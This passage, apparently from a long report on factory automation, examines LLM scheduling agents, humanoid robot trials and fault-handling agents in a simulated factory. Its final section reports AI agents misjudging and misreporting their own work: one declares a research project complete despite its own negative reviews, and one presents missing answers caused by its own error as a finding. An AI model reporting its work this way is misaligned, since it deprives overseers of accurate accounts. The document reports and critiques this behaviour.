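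ReflecSched also did about as well as the best dispatching rule for each problem. This is a respectable result, because a planner cannot know in advance which rule will be best, but it means that a system using simulation and note-writing only roughly matched a well-chosen simple rule.

A language model can also write a new scheduling rule, which then runs without the model. Google uses such a rule in its data centres. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write variants of a program, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. Engineers applied it to Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines. A machine with full memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so a poor assignment leaves capacity unused. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula that compares the processor capacity and memory a job needs with what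 each machine has free.

Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the scheduling formula did better than the existing one in a simulator based on past workloads. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

Borg places jobs without a person approving each one, which is a counterexample to the claim that machines cannot schedule work. However, the setting is very favourable. The problem is closer to packing boxes than to scheduling a job shop. Each computer can report its own free memory, and moving a job between computers requires no physical handling. People also chose what the formula should optimise and built the simulator that scored it.

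### Language models as translators

In most of the designs above, a language model does work that older software does well. A more natural use of the model is to translate a planner's request into input for a solver, which then computes the schedule.

DScheLLM has a second mode, in which the model prepares the problem and OR-Tools solves it. When several things go wrong at once, the model works through them one at a time and writes an updated list of operations, times and machine outages for the solver. Zhang and colleagues found that every list was in a form the solver could use, but such a list can still describe the shop incorrectly, for instance if the model leaves out an outage. The model was also bad at judging when it needed the solver. When it was free to choose, it tried to write the schedule itself for two-thirds of the complicated disruptions. Zhang and colleagues do not propose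 DScheLLM as a replacement for exact solvers.

Grumbach and Görlitz tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a made-up factory with six jobs of two operations each and four machines. They wrote eight requests and ran each three times from a fresh start. One request took a machine out of service for the first 40 minutes, another fixed one operation to a given machine at an exact time, and a third put production cost ahead of makespan. The agent translated each request into changes to the model of the factory, ran the scheduling software and explained the result. A separate program checked that the changes were correct, that nothing else had changed, and that the schedule could be carried out.

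All 24 sessions passed. The median session took 44.5 seconds, of which the schedule search took about 17 milliseconds. In a second experiment, the agent had to write code for an objective or a condition that the software did not yet have. Six of its seven attempts produced code that passed every check, and the other ran out of time.

The result is impressive but covers a small range of tasks. The 24 sessions used only eight requests, all precisely worded, and the researchers knew them when they wrote the agent's instructions. Even a perfect score on 24 independent samples of real requests would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. A real planner might just say that the Hamburg order is getting urgent, and the agent would have to work out whether this means a new deadline, a higher priority or a phone call.

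### What people still supply

Computing a good schedule is largely a solved problem when the data are correct and the objective is clear. The tests above did not compare software with human planners, so we cannot tell from them how much better or worse the software is. But nobody could search thousands of alternatives by hand while a machine stands idle. People are still needed mainly to provide the data and set the objective.

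People choose the objective that a schedule should meet. In a test on a made-up factory, the schedule with the shortest makespan, or total production time, took 4,800 seconds and cost 30 units. When cost was given priority, the schedule cost 12 units but took 9,000 seconds. Both schedules are correct answers, and which is better depends on whether faster production or lower cost matters more.

People also often supply the true processing times. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt note that some of the quantities a scheduler most needs, such as the remaining time of an operation and the wear on a tool, may not be observed. Small errors in these times can change which schedule is best. Suppose job A's metal arrives partly machined and needs only half an hour on machine 1, but the database still lists three hours. Starting A first would now finish everything in 6.5 hours, while starting B first would still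 take seven. A solver using the database would start B first and prove that schedule optimal.

Other facts are missing from the database, such as whether a breakdown ruined the part being made. After the breakdown in the example, the last job ends at hour 10 only if the hour of work on B is still usable. If the part is scrap and the shop has a replacement ready for machine 2, the last job ends at hour 11. A person has to inspect the part, or a camera and a program have to do so reliably.

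The models of the shop also omit many practical constraints. ReflecSched assumes that operators and tools are always available, that space for waiting parts is unlimited, and that setting up a machine takes the same time regardless of the previous job. Precision Tool, the shop in Minnesota, can change over its machines only while staff are there. ReflecSched's model would allow a schedule with a changeover at three in the morning, but at Precision Tool the lathe would stand idle until someone came in.

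More detailed models can include such limits, and APEX has settings for shifts, staff, materials and preparation work. Somebody still has to enter the limits and keep them current. Grumbach and Görlitz describe a manufacturer whose planning system received updates once a day while conditions in the shop changed hourly, and whose employees repeatedly overrode its plans. They also cite a study of three other manufacturers that had trouble with their data, relied on consultants and put a lot of effort into running the software.

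More of this could be automated. Machines can report their own stoppages, stock systems can report missing material, and an AI agent could ask the sales department which order matters most. None of the tests measured how well an agent would do this. An AI manager can also fail to schedule anyone.

A schedule does not strictly need human approval before it reaches the factory floor. Grumbach and Görlitz cite a scenario from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which schedules can go to production automatically or to a user as recommendations. In their own design, a planner would release each schedule, and the company would separately approve any change to the rules behind it. Approving rule changes is harder to automate, because a program can check whether the code applies a new rule correctly but not whether the rule is the one the company wanted.

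## Trials of learning robots on factory and warehouse tasks

A schedule can assign a job to a machine overnight, but something still has to load the part, and many factories use robot arms for this. An engineer programs the arm to move through a list of positions in the same order every time. *New Labor Clocks In*, a City News Service article about robots in Chinese factories, reports cycle times as low as 10 seconds for such an arm. But the arm needs every part to be in its programmed position, and it can't simply continue when the line switches to a different product.

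Several companies are testing robots that learn their movements from examples. Most of these robots are humanoids, with two arms and roughly human proportions. Most of the published results come from the companies that make the robots.

### How a robot learns a task

Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, describes one in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). This model also takes in the current positions of the robot's joints. It outputs an "action chunk", a short run of movements for both arms, then takes in new images and produces the next chunk.

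Training usually starts with demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The network then learns to predict the operator's next movements from the images. Xiaomi's model learned from about 200 million recorded time steps, some from operators taking Lego apart and folding towels. Its developers also trained it on more than 80 million samples that pair images with text, so that it would keep general knowledge of objects. For the next version, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), they used over 100,000 hours of recordings, and performance kept improving as they added data and made the model larger.

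A model with general training may need few demonstrations to learn a new task. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, first trained its Helix model on about 500 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations. According to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026), another eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to teach it to handle packages.

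Robots that learn by imitation see few examples of what to do when a part slips, because operators mostly show the task going well. Reinforcement learning helps by having the robot attempt the task itself. A person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Some of this can happen in simulation. Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* describes how Xiaomi taught its robot to keep its balance by running thousands of virtual copies through hundreds of millions of random disturbances.

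A robot trained this way has some autonomy, because it can respond to an awkward grip that no engineer planned for. But people still choose the task, lay out the station and decide what counts as success.

### Loading nuts at Xiaomi

In March 2026 Xiaomi reported a trial in its car factory, where two humanoids worked at one assembly station. They took self-tapping nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them in a fixture, and the station then tightened the nuts. According to Robotics and Automation News, placing the nuts is difficult because the grooves inside each nut must line up with a pin, the nut sits slightly differently in the hand each time, and the pin's magnetism pulls the nut out of position.

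The robots ran for three hours and kept to the station's 76-second cycle time, with a success rate of 90.2%. By July the rate was 98%, which TechNode reports was one percentage point below that of human workers.

An eight-hour shift at 76 seconds per cycle has 379 cycles. If the cycle time holds, the robots would fail about 37 times a shift at the March rate and about 8 times at the July rate, while people would fail about 4 times. The work each failure creates depends on how soon it is caught. Somebody can remove a crooked nut in a few seconds if the station stops and signals the fault, but finding a missing nut after the car has moved on takes much longer.

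In *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (2026), the Chinese journalist Xin Wenhui calls 90.2% and 98% "two-sided" rates. This presumably means a cycle counts as a success only if the nuts on both sides are right. If so, and if the two sides fail independently, the success rate for each side rose from about 95% to 99%.

Xiaomi's robots also started on two new tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins, and succeeded 90% of the time at each. The panels are large and flexible. Xin reports that when one doesn't go into its slot, the robot detects the resistance, shifts the panel slightly and tries again, which can work where repeating the same motion would fail. The only evidence of endurance at panel sorting is one uncut 15-minute video.

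After four months of practice with nuts, the robots did about as well on the new tasks as they had at first on the old one. The new tasks may be harder, so the practice may still have helped. But a plant that needs 98% would probably have to spend months on each new station.

### Sorting packages for 200 hours

On 13 May 2026 Figure streamed its robots sorting packages in a test planned to last one eight-hour shift. The robots had to find the barcode on each package and place the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. People need about three seconds per package, and Tech Times reports that the robots worked at a similar speed. The robots did all their computing on board, and Figure said that nobody was steering them remotely.

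The robots completed the eight hours and Figure let them continue. After 64 hours they had sorted more than 80,000 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. Figure's autonomous logistics run lasted 200 hours, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). At the same speed, the robots would have sorted about 250,000 packages in that time.

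In the package test, three robots shared the work at first, and others joined later. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* describes two arrangements that kept the belt supplied. If a robot got stuck or met a situation outside its expected behaviour, the software could reset it automatically, and it then went back to work. If a robot had a hardware or software problem, it could leave for maintenance and another would take its place. This is a good use of spare machines because the robots are interchangeable and a swap takes little time, but someone still has to repair the robot that left.

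Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, reported "zero failures" after the first day. He must have meant that the operation had not stopped, because viewers could see mistakes. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. At this speed, about 10,000 packages pass through in an eight-hour shift, so even a 1% error rate would leave about 100 that the scanner can't read.

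Nobody had to deal with those errors during the test. It took place in Figure's own building, on a looped belt that tipped the packages back into the chute they came from. A package with its barcode facing up came round again, whereas in a real sorting centre it would go to the wrong place or to a person. Howard also pointed out that the robots did only a small part of the job and none of the exception handling that a logistics centre needs.

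The run is impressive evidence of endurance, since it lasted more than three times as long as a lights-out shop's weekend. However, it doesn't show that stops are very rare. A system that stops once every 67 hours on average has a 5% chance of running for 200 hours without stopping, but it is more likely than not to stop during a 60-hour weekend. Jungco (2026) also notes in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* that nobody independent audited the results.

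### Loading sheet metal at BMW

In 2025 Figure's earlier model, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts on a production line at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took parts from a rack and placed three of them on a fixture for ordinary industrial robots to weld. It had about two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and handled over 90,000 parts. They worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the trial used two robots.

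Figure doesn't report how often its robots met its three goals, which were a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions in a shift. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot could place parts wrongly in four of them and still meet the placement goal. It could also meet the goal of no interventions only if it corrected those errors itself, or if a person could correct them without pausing the robot.

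The totals also suggest that the robots spent much of their time waiting. At three parts every 84 seconds, they could have loaded about 160,000 parts in 1,250 hours, but they loaded a little over half that many. They may have been waiting for the line, or the running time may include tests. Neither would be a fault in the robots, but the gap makes hours of operation a poor guide to output.

### Slower than a worker at ZhaoFeng

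ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses 15 humanoid robots from Leju Robotics at 15 workstations to load and unload more than ten types of part, with inner diameters from 80 to 120 millimetres. City News Service reports that after a year the robots had run for around 1,000 hours, handled over 60,000 parts and kept their success rate above 98%.

Learning robots are slow, taking 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. A robot can make up for some of this if it can run overnight, but it would need between 19 and 21 hours to load as many parts as the worker does in eight.

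Failures would also add up across the robots. At 40 seconds a part, each robot completes 720 cycles in an eight-hour shift, and at a 98% success rate about 14 of them fail. If all 15 robots worked the whole shift and every failure needed a person, someone would have to intervene about every two minutes. That would be a full-time job, although the robots may be able to fix most failures by trying again.

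The robots probably do not work whole shifts yet. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each ran for about 67 hours in a year. One worker could have loaded the same 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or just over six weeks.

AGIBOT, another Chinese robot maker, has proposed a measure that makes this sort of comparison easier. It announced the "Worken" on 29 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* gives the formula:

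useful work hours = active robots × autonomous hours per robot × output efficiency ratio

The ratio compares the work completed with a benchmark for the task. At ZhaoFeng the robots averaged one part a minute over their running time. With the skilled worker's 15 seconds per part as the benchmark, the ratio is 0.25, and 1,000 robot-hours come to 250 useful hours. This is a better measure than hours logged or robots shipped. But a company can raise its score by picking an easy benchmark. The formula also leaves out the time people spend helping the robots, so a robot that needs a technician beside it all day could get the same score as one that works alone.

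### Higher success rates on narrower tasks

Other trials reportedly had far fewer errors. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (July 2026) described a robot called the G2 that completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error, or one task every 12.6 seconds. On a line that makes parts for seat belts, another G2 tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. The speed of a learning robot therefore depends a lot on the task.

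A single shift without errors leaves some doubt about the true error rate. A robot with a 99.87% success rate would average about three failures in 2,283 tasks, but would complete them all without an error about one time in twenty. Clubic reports a longer test in which an AGIBOT robot worked on a tablet production line for 64 hours with a 99.99% success rate. At Xiaomi's pace of 379 cycles a shift, that rate would mean one failure in about 26 shifts. But Clubic adds that AGIBOT's line was set up for the demonstration, whereas Xiaomi's robots had to fit into a car factory that was already running.

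Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, a Chinese sewing equipment maker, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for sewing. The robots succeed 97% of the time with one type of fabric and one type of garment. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that they can do individual processes well but cannot run an entire production flow without people.

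### The work around the task

Lou's remark applies to all of these trials. In each one, people picked a task that repeats hundreds or thousands of times a day, prepared the station and trained the robot for it. None of the robots had to change the station over to another product, repair a machine or decide how to handle a contradictory order.

Preparation takes a long time. When Leju's robots arrived at ZhaoFeng, they couldn't grip the parts steadily, and they went through about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice while engineers adjusted the grip force and the software. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past caused problems that had not come up in the laboratory. On a rough scale given by City News Service, a model trained in simulation scores between 30 and 60, recordings from a training ground raise the score to about 80, and only data from the production line itself raises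 it above 98. At Spartanburg, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

This is practical in a car factory, because the same station will load the same nut for years, but it would make little sense at Precision Tool, the machine shop in Minnesota, where a new customer may want only a short run of parts.

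People also still do the repairs. At BMW, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. Motors, wiring and electronics share a tight space there and get hot. Figure's engineers redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, a fix that no robot on the factory floor could have devised or carried out.

The tasks in the trials also differ from those that bring people into an unattended plant. Companies train robots on frequent tasks because those provide the most data and save the most labour. A lights-out shop may have dozens of jobs that bring someone in at the weekend, such as refilling a bar feeder, each coming up only a few times a year. Loading a bar is physically no harder than loading sheet metal, but nobody will record 15,000 attempts at every one of these jobs. A robot that could do most of them passably without special training would be worth more to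 that shop than one that does a single frequent task without error.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) described the biggest challenge in robotics as generalization, which means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. The best recent test of this ability took place in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where Figure had never collected data. The company published the results, for a new model called Helix 2.5, in September 2026.

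The robots had three jobs, each with strict rules. Infobae lists them:

- Tidying a living room meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
- A folded towel had to have its four corners within about an inch of each other, and the robot had three minutes for each towel.
- In a made bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth. The limit was a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

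The robot got no credit for partly finishing a job, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and used one unchanged version of the model for each job in all 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot.

Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* by Alexander Levi of the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

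To test where this ability came from, Figure trained a second model with the same design and the same demonstrations of the three jobs, recorded elsewhere. The only difference was that this model had not first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. It completed 9% of attempts (Levi gives 8.3%). None of the three jobs made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the gain can't come simply from training on many videos of those jobs.

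The gap in success rates looks larger than the difference in skill because failures compound across steps. If tidying a room succeeded as often as the average job and each of 14 toys were an independent step, a 9% success rate would correspond to about 84% per toy, and 56% to about 96%. The result is still an advance, since 96% per toy in an unfamiliar house is close to the success rate Xiaomi's robots achieved in March with one familiar nut.

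A factory can train its robots on site, so the amount of new data they need matters more than their success rate on the first day, although 56% would be far too low as a final rate. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Helix 2.5 reached about the same success rate as the older Helix 02 with half as much data for the task, even though Figure had trained the older model where it was tested. If that carries over to factories, changeover will cost less.

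Figure found that its models improve predictably with more video. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times as much as the smallest, and each doubling made the model better at predicting the robot's next movement. This is encouraging, but the comparison measured prediction rather than completed jobs, so we can't use it to estimate how much more video the robot would need to go from completing 56% of jobs to 99%.

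The robots could also recover from some of their mistakes. After a bad grasp or fold, a robot might step back and change its stance, or walk to the other side of the bed and continue there. This ability to recover is more relevant to running a shop unattended at night than a perfect run of identical parts.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Some roboticists doubt that more video will be enough. The best-known argument comes from Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work within decades.

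Brooks argues that in machine learning's great successes with speech, images and text, engineers first prepared the data to suit human senses and language, though people often describe the networks as having learned everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Touch has no such tradition, and nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back.

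Brooks argues that a robot trained only on video of hands lacks the touch data that dexterity depends on. One of the plans he criticized was Figure's *Project Go-Big*, which aims to train robots on video of people. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with about a thousand at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

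Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument, since his current company makes warehouse robots on wheels, but that doesn't make it wrong. The match experiment shows that numb fingertips make a person slow and clumsy, which would be costly on a production line. It doesn't show that the task is impossible without feeling in the fingertips, because the woman did light the match. She could also still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm.

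Robot makers have responded mostly by adding touch sensors. AutoInformed quotes Adcock saying that Figure 03's hands have tactile sensors and cameras in the palms. Xiaomi's robots combine two cameras with a sensor at the fingertips. Clubic explains that a robot using only cameras can lose track of whether it is holding the nut when there are reflections or its view is blocked, while a robot using only touch can mistake one finger brushing another for contact with the nut. For this task, Xiaomi's engineers came to agree with Brooks that vision isn't enough, but their robots reached 98% with far fewer than 17,000 sensors.

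Figure has also shown Helix 02 using touch to do finer work. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* lists unscrewing a bottle cap, picking up a pill, using a syringe and taking metal parts out of a cluttered bin. These tasks challenge Brooks more directly than sorting packages does, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

The Helix 2.5 result is weaker evidence against Brooks than it first appears. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already argued that robots could learn to fold towels without touch. A robot can pinch and pull a towel, see how it is lying, and needs a precision of only one to three centimetres. Making beds and picking up toys seem similar. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fastening at least one of its buttons.

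Brooks also predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for prepared stations. Aitu estimates that a fabric-handling robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, and the G2 was already faster than a worker at one task. A factory can also reduce the dexterity a job needs, as Xiaomi did by using an automatic feeder to present the nuts and a machine to tighten them. Brooks's argument is stronger for unprepared jobs, such as clearing a jammed bar feeder, where a worker often can't see the obstruction and finds it by feel.

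## Experiments on machines that detect and correct their own errors

Dealing with a fault, such as a jammed bar feeder, takes five steps: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, choosing a remedy, confirming that it worked, and knowing when to stop and call a person. An experienced operator may do all this in a minute or two, but machines are much better at some steps than at others.

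The coolant system at Precision Tool, a Minnesota machine shop, performs most of the steps of self-correction for a single fault. When a sensor detects a low coolant level, valves refill the tank, and the same sensor can confirm that the level has risen. The system doesn't have to find the cause, because its builders assumed that coolant runs low through normal use. If a tank leaked, a system that refilled it at every low reading could pour coolant onto the floor all weekend while the sensor confirmed each refill.

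### What ordinary monitoring already does

Factories already have a lot of monitoring. An alarm alerts somebody when a reading crosses a limit. An interlock blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a spindle while the door is open. Predictive maintenance uses measurements such as vibration, temperature and motor current to estimate when a part will wear out, so the shop can replace it before it breaks.

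These tools are good at noticing faults and stopping machines if an engineer has chosen what to measure and where to set the limits. They do much less to find causes. One stuck valve can set off a dozen alarms on different machines, and a technician has to trace them back to the valve. People usually fix the fault as well. For example, maintenance software can order a new bearing, but somebody has to fit it.

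### Missed failures and false alarms

A robot that learned its movements from examples has no complete list of faults to check against, but it can still measure the outcome. When Xiaomi's robots sort side panels, for instance, resistance means a panel has missed its slot. Software can also look for warning signs before anything goes wrong, such as camera images unlike those from successful attempts, or planned movements that change from moment to moment.

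How good such a detector is depends on the share of failures it catches and the share of good cycles on which it raises a false alarm. Engineers can usually catch more failures by making the detector more sensitive, but it then also raises more false alarms.

At the success rate Xiaomi reported in July, its nut-loading robots would fail in about 8 of the 379 cycles in a shift. A detector that caught 90% of failures and raised a false alarm on 2% of good cycles would catch about seven failures a shift, miss about one and raise about seven false alarms. If the robots improved until they failed only once in a thousand cycles, the same detector would still raise seven or eight false alarms a shift, but it would catch a real failure only about once in three shifts. Staff who answered every alarm would then find nothing wrong more than 95% of the time.

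A detector that is useful on a mediocre robot can therefore be a nuisance on a good one. If the robot responds to an alarm by taking another look with a second camera, a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds. But if it stops at night until somebody drives in, false alarms could reduce output more than the failures would. False alarms are also likely to be more common in a plant than in a laboratory. Oil stains and changing light caused trouble for the robots at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng, and a detector that treated every unfamiliar image as a warning would react to them even when the robot had a good grip.

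### A simulated factory with hidden faults

Language-model agents might be able to handle faults that no engineer listed. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Köhle, Anicic and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens tested this in a simulated factory. They modelled it on a real demonstration line that puts up to five wooden blocks on a plate. Six stations surround a hexagonal conveyor belt. One dispenses plates, two insert blocks, and the others inspect, recycle and deliver the product.

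The agents ran the line by calling commands for actions such as moving a plate or inserting a block. All of them used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters that ran on one workstation graphics card. Before each decision, software gave the agent an updated list of plate positions, stocks of blocks and inspection results. It also hid commands that were physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that had not yet reached the inspection station.

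The researchers compared three ways of dividing control. In the monolithic design, a single agent could use every command. In the orchestrator design, a central agent ran the belt and delegated the other work to an agent at each station. The peer-to-peer design had no central agent, so the station agents sent messages to one another and each moved plates along its own part of the belt.

Each design attempted nine challenges, ten times each. The figures show how often it completed the order.

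| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five identical blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Five different blocks from one station | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Blocks from two stations, one of them rotated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4. The same, but a person must refill an empty magazine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5. The same as 3, but with a defective block at the first attempt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
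| 6. Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7. All blocks at one assembly station are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8. An assembly station signals success but inserts nothing | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9. A belt section signals success but doesn't move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The averages make the agents look better at handling faults than they were, because most of the challenges were fairly routine. On the last three challenges alone, the orchestrator design averaged 63% and each of the other designs averaged 80%.

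In challenge 8, an agent that relied on the station's signal would send out an empty plate. The inspection result contradicted the signal, so the agent had to work out that the assembly station was at fault and switch to the other one. The monolithic agent did this in all ten runs. In challenge 7, where the blocks were bad, its written reasoning proposed trying the other station "just in case". This was more a sensible guess than a diagnosis, but the next inspection confirmed it had worked.

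Hidden faults slowed production. When everything worked, the monolithic agent took 77 seconds on average to complete an order for five different blocks. The same order took about 220 seconds in challenges 7 and 8. Computing cost less than one cent for a simple order and about 26 cents for the worst runs.

Those worst runs were the orchestrator's failures in challenge 7. The central agent kept going back and forth between the assembly and inspection agents and never tried the other assembly station. The runs timed out after about 17 minutes on average. The agent's instructions included rules for routing plates after an inspection, which may have led it to repeat the routine.

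But the orchestrator was the best design for the stuck belt. Its central agent dealt mainly with routing and sent the plate round the other way in all ten runs. The monolithic agent, which had to handle everything at once, often got caught in long series of retries. In the peer-to-peer design, information about the fault had to pass through several agents.

In every design, the agents had a command for requesting a refill but none for asking a person to help with a broken machine, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have known when to give up. They also avoided the faults rather than repairing them, which was possible because the line had a second assembly station and a belt that ran in both directions. A lathe with one bar feeder has no such alternative. The inspection station gave correct results in all nine challenges. If it had failed silently as well, the agents might have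 recycled good products or delivered bad ones.

Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, and the simulation left out sensor noise and communication delays. However, the model was small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better.

### Digital twins and the move out of the laboratory

The list of plate positions worked like a simple digital twin, a software model of a plant that stays synchronised with the real equipment. According to the Stuttgart dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a twin gives an agent a representation of the plant, including sensor readings and descriptions of what each component can do. It also provides services that turn the agent's text into operations on the equipment. The dissertation's prototypes used this arrangement to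 plan tasks, respond to events and choose machine settings by simulation.

Köhle and colleagues tested how much the list helped by removing it from the monolithic agent, which then had to infer the state of the factory from its past actions. Its average success rate fell from 93% to 88%, and on the stuck belt it succeeded in two runs out of ten instead of four. These differences are small for so few runs, but a plausible explanation is that without the list, the agent could not determine whether a plate was in the wrong place because the belt had failed or because its record was wrong.

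A digital twin is only useful while it matches the plant. If a technician moves a fixture and nobody updates the twin, the agent will plan for a layout that no longer exists. The dissertation lists the need for precise digital models as a limitation, along with heavy computing demands and the need for people to step in when safety is at stake.

Agents can also test a remedy in simulation before applying it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, warn that unverified decisions can damage equipment or disrupt production. Köhle and colleagues suggest a cautious version of their system, in which agents would write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer would approve it before it reached the machines. This would be safer, but it would lose the main advantage of having an agent on the line, because a fixed program can't respond to unforeseen faults.

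The review by Henkel and colleagues found that few of these systems had left the laboratory. Of the 88 systems it covered, 71 were meant to assist users and 24 to diagnose or manage faults; some did both. Most were not shown to keep working when one of their components failed. There are probably more systems in use than the review found, because its search ended in September 2025 and companies may keep working systems confidential. But in October 2026 Ren and colleagues still described industrial applications as at an early stage and often dependent on predefined workflows. On their five-level scale, an agent at level 2 can finish a well-defined task alone but needs help when something unexpected happens.

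### Language models judging their own work

An agent running a plant would also have to judge things that no sensor measures, such as whether its diagnosis makes sense. In 2023 experiments, language models often could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Models have improved a lot since then, and those that reason before answering coped with the errors that Sinha and colleagues planted in the models' records. More recent tests suggest that models notice many of their mistakes but often respond badly to them.

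In one such test, researchers from Princeton and other institutions gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished AI research papers, with six days and a $3,000 budget for each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents' own reviews had already raised many of the same problems, but the agents added caveats and continued with unpromising lines of work.

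R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that the agents' reviews of their own papers never recommended acceptance, yet one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. When outside review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that can't explain why the agents failed to act on criticisms from their own reviews.

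Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a case where a model noticed a problem but got the cause wrong. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much background as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A similar error in a factory would be an agent setting a camera's exposure wrong and then reporting a sudden rise in defective parts.

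In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate an action as more correct or less risky when it appears to be their own. A plant could try to reduce this bias by presenting an agent's decisions as someone else's to the model that checks them.

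However, a checker without that bias may still be unable to see the error. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human evaluators found that GPT-5.5 did 6.3% of them to a professional standard. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the score from an AI judge was almost three times as high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are particularly bad at using. The AI judge ranked the AI models in the right order, so it could still help a company choose between them.

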